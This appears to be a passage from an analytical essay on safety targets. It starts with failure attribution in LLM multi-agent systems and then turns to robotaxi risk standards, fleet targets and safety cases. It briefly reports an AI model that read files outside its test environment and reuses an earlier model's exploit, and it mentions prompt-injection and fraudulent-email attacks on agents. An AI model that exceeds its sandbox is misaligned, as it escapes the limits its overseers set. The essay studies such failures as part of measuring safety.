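The model was best at identifying the agent responsible for a failure when it read the whole log at once, and best at identifying the step when it read the log one step at a time. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, it almost never found the right step. Even the accuracy figure for agents can overstate the model's ability, because a judge gets credit for naming the right agent at the wrong step, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out.

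A judge that identifies the responsible agent 53.5 percent of the time is too inaccurate for an at-fault target. Suppose a team of five agents fails 100 times and one agent is responsible for 10 of those failures. If the judge's mistakes are spread evenly over the other agents, it will attribute about 16 failures to that agent. If the developers then halve the agent's errors, the count will fall only to about 13, so a 50 percent improvement will be measured as 17 percent.

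The method is more useful for deciding what to repair. In the one team with enough logs to compare, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. GPT-4o is also long out of date, and newer models probably do better. But *DCFA* (September 2026) still describes existing methods as often shallow and weaker on long logs.

Papers disagree about which agent is at fault for a failure, and better models will not settle this. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, and they blame the agent that made the earliest decisive error, here the first agent. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) blames the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker missed the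 error. In the language of traffic conflicts, the first agent is the initiator and the checker is the responder. *ASCon* (2026) allows several agents and steps to be at fault, which suits a safety target better, since repairing either agent would have prevented the failure.

Whether an error counts as decisive also depends on what happens after it is corrected. Zhang and colleagues' formal definition adjusts the later steps so that they are correct too. A harmless slip at step 2 could then count as decisive even if the real blunder came at step 9, because the corrected run would no longer contain the blunder. Their experts avoided this by looking for the most serious errors. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead lets the run continue on its own after the correction, so the blunder would probably happen again and the error at step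 9 would count as decisive.

Developers could check what a correction would have changed by rerunning the team of agents from the corrected step, several times because language models vary from run to run. The judge in *Who Broke the System?* (2026) only reads the log and estimates the effect of a correction. That takes less computation, but it gives up one of software's main advantages over cars, the ability to rerun a failure. All these methods also need a complete log, which an outsider's agent is unlikely to supply.

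### What driving has and software agents lack

| | Driving | Software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of exposure | Miles driven | No agreed unit: attempts, scenarios, completions or tasks |
| Human baseline | Crashes per mile on similar roads | No agreed baseline: the injection tests above compare models with other models |
| Incident reports | Compulsory crash reports to NHTSA | Mostly voluntary, with duties beginning for severe incidents |
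| Duty of care | Traffic law and long experience of negligence cases | Little case law |

Without an agreed unit, the same test can be reported with very different success rates. With safeguards on, the weaker coding attacker succeeded in 2 percent of attempts, or in 45 percent of scenarios. Tasks would be a more natural unit for users, but they can range from renaming a file to running a company's payroll. A workable compromise might be to count by type of action, such as harmful payments per million payments, and to report the money at stake.

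A human baseline would be easier to obtain than it was for cars, because office workers also fall for fraudulent emails and researchers could give them the same scenarios as the agents. An agent that fell for a smaller share of fraudulent emails than a person would not necessarily cause less harm, because it may read thousands of emails in the time a person reads fifty.

Incident counts depend on how thoroughly someone has looked for incidents. One of Anthropic's testing partners caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its test environment. The partner then investigated and found that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same exploit. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity and acknowledges that external evaluators, not its own tests, caught this and other recent cases.

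Law has begun to fill this gap. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, both covered by Anthropic's compliance framework, provide for reports of serious incidents to public authorities. Because they focus on severe harm, a mistaken payment or a lost folder would normally go uncounted, whereas American robotaxi companies long had to report even a scraped bumper. Neither the Act nor the code supplies a unit of exposure or a human baseline.

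Duties of care are the least settled. Hammond and colleagues note that courts have said little about what users and developers should expect of AI agents. If neither the user nor the developer could reasonably have foreseen a harm, perhaps nobody is liable. When several agents contribute to a harm, courts could use joint and several liability, which lets the injured person collect the whole loss from any one responsible party. But a court must first decide that somebody was responsible, and there is no standard for AI agents equivalent to the careful and competent driver.

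## Writing the target and showing that it is met

Driving has the human baselines, crash reports and case law that software agents lack, so we can write a complete safety target for a robotaxi fleet and test much of it against real data. But somebody first has to decide how strict the target should be, and the principles in use lead to targets that differ by a factor of hundreds.

### How strict to be

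*Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) applies three principles from a European railway standard to automated cars on motorways. *As low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP, sets an upper limit on risk that no activity may exceed and a lower limit below which nobody has to act. Between the two, operators must keep reducing a risk until the next reduction isn't worth its cost. *Minimum endogenous mortality* limits the added risk of death from any one technology to a twentieth of the death rate at about age ten, when people are least likely to die. *At least as good as the existing system* requires a new system to be no riskier than the one it replaces. This is close to a positive risk balance, except that equal risk is acceptable.

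The table compares the principles on one scale, assuming each person spends 300 hours a year in a car and travels 9,000 miles. The figure for human drivers uses the American rate of about one death per 74 million miles, which Koopman and Widen cite. The comparison is rough, partly because that rate includes deaths of people outside the car.

| Principle | Deaths allowed per million people per year |
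|---|---|
| At least as good as human driving | about 120 |
| ALARP, upper limit | about 100 |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | 2.5 |
| Mobileye's one death per billion hours | 0.3 |
| ALARP, lower limit | about 0.1 |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | no figure |

The ALARP limits come from an engineering consultancy, because the railway standard gives none. They correspond roughly to the risks of dying on the road and of being struck by lightning.

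Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took their figure of one in a billion per hour from airbags and aviation. In aviation, it is the chance that a wing falls off in mid-air. They get a thousandfold improvement on human drivers by assuming a human rate of one death per 30 million miles. The improvement is about four hundredfold when measured against the rate of one per 74 million miles.

ALARP can be stricter than a positive risk balance. Suppose a fleet has half the death rate of human drivers, and a free software change would prevent a tenth of its remaining deaths. The fleet already has a positive risk balance, but under ALARP the company must still make the change.

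"Absence of unreasonable risk" does not set a numerical limit. American regulators weigh how useful the product is, how likely and severe the harm is, and whether a safer design was feasible. Koopman and Widen explain that, in practice, regulators apply the principle to one feature at a time, through recalls. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. The roads might become much more dangerous, yet regulators might find no specific defect to recall.

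Junietz and colleagues conclude that passengers and other people need different limits. Passengers choose to ride, so their limit is about 2.2 deaths per billion kilometres, somewhat above the present rate of about 1.5 on German motorways. The limit for everyone else tightens as automated cars become more common, and it becomes stricter than the passengers' limit once Germany has about 1.6 million of them. This second limit protects the average non-passenger, but it does less for people who live on the few streets where a small fleet drives, because it is loose while the fleet's share of national traffic is small.

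### Public opinion and the cost of waiting

Surveys generally find that people want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers, but don't establish how much safer. For *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 residents of Tianjin, China. Half judged death rates for ordinary cars and half for self-driving ones. Respondents wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as ordinary cars, which means preventing 75 to 80 percent of deaths.

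The same survey also supports a much higher figure, because the risk that half the respondents accepted for self-driving cars was 350 times lower than the risk on the world's roads. If the fourfold to fivefold figure compares the two halves of the sample, respondents also accepted ordinary cars only if they were 70 to 90 times safer than today's. Since people ride in ordinary cars every day, the fourfold to fivefold multiple is probably a better guide than the absolute risk that respondents accepted.

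British respondents were less demanding. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* describes a survey in which 37 percent would use an automated vehicle as safe as a competent and careful driver, 57 percent would use a slightly safer one, and about three in four would use a much safer one. Under 4 percent would accept one slightly less safe than such a driver. In a second survey, from February 2025, support for introducing the vehicles widely almost doubled if they reduced deaths and serious injuries by 10 percent.

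Public opinion may also have little to do with crash data. Gallup found that nearly six in ten Americans think roads would be safest with only or mostly human-operated vehicles. Waymo's cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which makes them between five and six times as safe on that measure. That would satisfy the Tianjin respondents if deaths had fallen as much.

A strict target could also lead to more deaths by delaying the technology. Kalra and Groves, two researchers at the think tank RAND, modelled 500 possible futures in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). In one, Americans could buy self-driving cars in 2020, when the cars were 10 percent safer than the average driver. By 2070 the cars would have saved 1.1 million lives. If regulators waited until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, the total would be 580,000. Early introduction saved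 more lives over the long term in every future they examined.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that cars improve faster when they drive more. Aviation offers some support. Junietz and colleagues report that each new generation of airliner began with a higher fatal accident rate than the aircraft already in service, and had the lowest rate of all after five to ten years. But if a company can learn nearly as much from a small fleet and simulation, holding back a large launch causes fewer deaths.

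Kalra herself warned that a backlash against an early crash could halt the industry, and thought the right threshold probably lay between slightly better and nearly perfect. (Her husband co-founded a driverless vehicle company, which RAND disclosed and said had no influence on the work.)

### Whether less total harm is enough

Koopman and Widen accept that a fleet must cause less harm than human drivers, but they don't think this is enough. They quote researcher Noah Goodall's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives on balance, but the benefit goes to people in cars while more pedestrians die. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90 percent, but every remaining death happens because an automated car rolled through a stop sign.

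A lower total can also hide bad driving. Suppose a company fits automatic emergency braking to all its cars and then adds software that drives worse than a person. The fleet may still be safer than the average human-driven car, because many older cars lack the braking system. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis of one driver-assistance feature whose early users had an estimated 11 percent more crashes with it on than with it off.

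Someone who puts total harm first can reply that refusing Goodall's fleet would save 100 pedestrians and let 1,000 other people die. Those deaths matter just as much, even though the crashes that cause them are familiar. On this view, every extra condition risks delaying a fleet that would save lives, as in RAND's model.

Reducing total harm and reducing negligent driving often call for the same action. If engineers can stop a car from rolling through stop signs, for example, they do both. The fleet can stay on the road during the repair if it is already saving many lives. The two aims conflict only when nobody can find a way to keep the benefit without shifting some of the harm from passengers to pedestrians. In that case, there is good reason to give pedestrians extra, though not unlimited, protection because, unlike the passengers, they did not choose the risk.

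It therefore makes sense to require both a large reduction in total harm and no increase in harm to pedestrians or cyclists. If the second requirement would lead to many deaths, a regulator could suspend it openly for a limited time. Koopman recommends separate requirements of this kind because in a single weighted score, a large gain for one group could outweigh a loss for another.

### A target for a robotaxi fleet

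The complete target below is for a fleet on surface streets in the five areas where Waymo operates, so that Waymo's record can be used to try it out. The human benchmarks come from Waymo, and the other numbers are illustrative.

1. Per million miles, the fleet may be involved in at most 0.94 injury crashes, 0.40 crashes with an airbag deployment, and 0.05 crashes with a serious injury or death, whoever is at fault.
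2. When another driver runs a red light, turns across the car's path or cuts in too closely, or a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle, at most 1 percent of the resulting conflicts may end in a collision. The limit applies to each error separately.
3. The fleet may commit at most one serious breach of the traffic rules per million miles, such as running a red light or passing a stopped school bus, even if nobody is hurt. No more than 20 cars may be stranded in one district at the same time.
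4. Per mile, the fleet may not injure pedestrians in more crashes than human drivers do in the same places. The same applies to cyclists.
5. The regulator reviews the target if any of the named errors becomes a quarter more or less frequent, if the human benchmark moves by a tenth, or if the fleet's share of traffic doubles.

The fleet must meet every clause of the target. It meets a numerical limit only if the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its true rate is below that limit, so a small fleet can't pass because of a few lucky months.

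The crash ceilings are a quarter of the human benchmarks, in line with the lower figure from Tianjin. A company can't meet them by arguing about fault, or by making its cars brake so abruptly that other drivers hit them and take the blame. Because the ceilings are separate, it also can't offset serious crashes with fewer scrapes. The margin is wide enough to rule out a risk subsidy from automatic braking alone. Such braking roughly halves the crashes in which a car hits the one ahead. Waymo puts these at about a quarter of all crashes, so automatic braking would reduce the total by only about 12 percent.

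| Outcome, per million miles | Ceiling | Waymo's rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Airbag deployments | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Serious injuries or deaths | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

On these figures, Waymo passes. But a fleet could meet the ceilings by avoiding difficult streets, where other people make more mistakes. The limits on conditional failure rates prevent this, because those rates measure how well the car handles other people's mistakes, however rarely it encounters them. The limits also stop a company from dismissing a whole type of crash as unavoidable. Each test should begin well before the other person's mistake, so that it doesn't excuse a car for approaching a school too fast.

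The regulator can check the 1 percent limit using the results of independent trials. If a system passes all n trials, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, because a system with failure rate p passes them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p × n is about 3. So 300 different simulated red-light conflicts without a collision are enough. If one ends in a collision, the company needs about 474 in total. Running one scenario 300 times would not count, because the trials would not be independent.

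The regulator should draw the scenarios from recorded traffic and keep them secret, since a developer who knows the test can tune the software to pass it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn of this and doubt that success in one set of scenarios is good evidence of success in others. Some errors also leave less room to react, so in practice each type of error would need its own limit, based partly on a reference driver and partly on an estimate of the risk that cannot be eliminated.

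The limit on rule breaches prevents a company from relying on the fact that most red-light violations hurt nobody. It would also catch deliberate design choices, such as the rolling stops that led regulators to make Tesla recall cars. Breaches are easier to measure than deaths, because a fleet can show that it meets the limit by driving three million miles without a breach. The rules need exceptions, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry. The cap on stranded cars covers failures that affect many cars at once but barely change the injury rate.

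The condition for pedestrians and cyclists prevents a company from making its passengers safer by putting other people at greater risk. Waymo meets it easily. The 95 percent upper limits on its injury crashes are about 13 with pedestrians and 16 with cyclists, far below the benchmarks of 93 and 65. A new fleet would have to drive about 9 million miles without a pedestrian injury crash to show that it was no worse for pedestrians. For smaller groups, such as wheelchair users, there may never be enough crash data, and the regulator would have to rely on scenario tests.

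Finally, the reviews prevent a company from relying on tests that no longer match conditions on the streets. If pedestrians start stepping out more often, for example, injuries can rise while the conditional failure rate stays the same. A review would not automatically loosen the ceilings, because the fleet's own driving may have caused the change. The regulator could detect such shifts quickly. If the cars record 400 dangerous cut-ins in a quarter, chance typically moves the count by about 20, so a change of 100 would be obvious.

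### How many miles a claim needs

The same arithmetic is discouraging for deaths because they are so rare. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a system that causes a fatal crash with probability p in each hour. They prove that if the company tests it for 1/p hours, the chance of no fatal crash is at least e⁻², or about 14 percent. For small p, the chance is actually about 37 percent. A test of that length therefore often fails to distinguish the system from one that never causes a fatal crash.

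For a target of one death per billion hours, 1/p is a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. That is too little for 95 percent confidence, since the 3/n rule requires three billion hours, or 90 billion miles, without a death. Waymo says it drives millions of miles a week. At 5 million miles a week, it would need almost 350 years to drive 90 billion.

Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes far fewer miles. Over 271 million miles, Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or death, against about 58 expected at its benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. That difference is enough to show that Waymo does better than human drivers on serious injuries and deaths combined.

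Whether it settles the question for deaths alone depends on how many of the 58 would have been fatal. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately on its data hub, but at most three of its own crashes can have been fatal. The table shows the most fatal crashes Waymo could have had with its 95 percent upper limit still below the human rate.

| Assumed share of serious crashes that are fatal | Fatal crashes expected from human drivers | Most that Waymo could have had |
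|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | not even zero is enough |
| 10% | 5.8 | 1 |
| 15% | 8.7 | 3 |

So 271 million miles are about the least that could support a claim about deaths, and one or two crashes could decide it.

Larger claims take more miles to prove. If a tenth of serious crashes are fatal, a fleet would need about 560 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it had cut fatal crashes by 75 percent. A fleet that had cut them by 80 percent would probably have two or three over that distance, with only about a 9 percent chance of having none. Small improvements are even harder to prove. A fleet that was 10 percent safer than human drivers, the threshold in RAND's early scenario, would typically need about 18 billion miles to prove it from deaths. By then its crashes would have killed about 220 people, compared with 243 at the human rate.

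Software changes make the problem worse. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the count of miles must restart if a single line of the planning code changes, because nobody can know whether the change introduced a new failure. This is correct if miles are the only evidence. But engineers usually know what a change affects, and a company's long record of safe releases is some reason to trust the next one.

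Waymo's crash record combines all its driverless releases, so it is better evidence about how the company produces software than about the release its cars run today. Suppose a new release drives 20 million miles before the next one replaces it. At Waymo's present rate, it would have about 13 injury crashes. If a defect doubled that rate, analysts would notice, because there would be about 27. But they could not notice a doubling of the serious-crash rate, because the expected number would rise only from 0.2 to 0.4.

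### The safety case

Companies use a safety case to argue that a system meets its safety target. This is the kind of structured argument that the UN's new rules on driverless vehicles require. It starts with a general claim, such as the absence of unreasonable risk, and breaks it into narrower claims that tests or documents can support. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) describes Waymo's version, which sorts the criteria for driving behaviour partly by how severe the harm could be and by the car's role in the conflict.

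Favaro and colleagues later published the twelve criteria that Waymo applies to each release. Several resemble clauses of the target above:

- Waymo predicts the new release's collision rate at each level of severity, using real and simulated collisions and near misses, and compares it with human drivers.
- It tests the release in conflicts that other road users start, and compares the results with a reference driver such as NIEON.
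- It checks compliance with traffic rules, and how often the car stops improperly or gets stranded.
- It examines encounters with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists separately.

Other criteria concern the work behind the release, such as whether engineers have analysed the known hazards and resolved the serious bugs.

The people responsible for each method write a report on the release. A committee of senior managers then makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board can approve a release for only some cities, introduce it gradually and cap the miles it may drive. The cap is useful when there is little evidence that the release is safe. If the tests can only show that a release causes fewer than 0.15 serious crashes per million miles, a cap of one million miles keeps the expected number of such crashes below 0.15 while real driving provides more evidence.

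This is a sensible way to combine weak evidence from many sources, but it relies heavily on judgement. Favaro and colleagues say that Waymo cannot yet add up all the risks into one number, so it combines them qualitatively. Waymo seldom judges the risk unreasonable because of a single failed indicator, although single events have blocked releases. By contrast, failing one clause of the target above means failing the whole target.

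Outsiders can't check most of the decision. Favaro and colleagues leave out the numerical thresholds, and argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. A reader therefore knows that Waymo requires a minimum score in collision tests, but not what the score is or how close a release came to failing. Of the five clauses above, outsiders could use public data to check only the crash ceilings and the condition for pedestrians and cyclists. The rest depend on simulations and driving logs that the company holds.

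Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had audited its safety case programme. According to Waymo's description, quoted in CleanTechnica (2025), the auditors reviewed policy documents and interviewed staff to check that Waymo applied its policies consistently. The audit is useful evidence that the process exists and that people follow it, but it doesn't show that the thresholds are strict enough or that a given release met them.

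Auditors also have no accepted standard to apply. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a vehicle is ready. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that participants struggled to define "safe enough". None reported a generally effective way to set acceptance criteria or argue that a system met them.

The law determines who sees the evidence before the cars reach the road. Under the approach in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), the manufacturer gives its safety case to an approval authority, which decides whether to approve the vehicle. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal vehicle standards, and Koopman and Widen note that regulators don't approve vehicles before release.

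A regulator with access to the logs could check the limit on rule breaches directly. To confirm that a limit of one breach per million miles is met, it would need at least three million miles of logs without a breach, or about 100,000 hours of driving. Nobody could watch all of it, so the regulator would need its own software to find possible breaches, and inspectors to review a random sample of the driving the software had passed.
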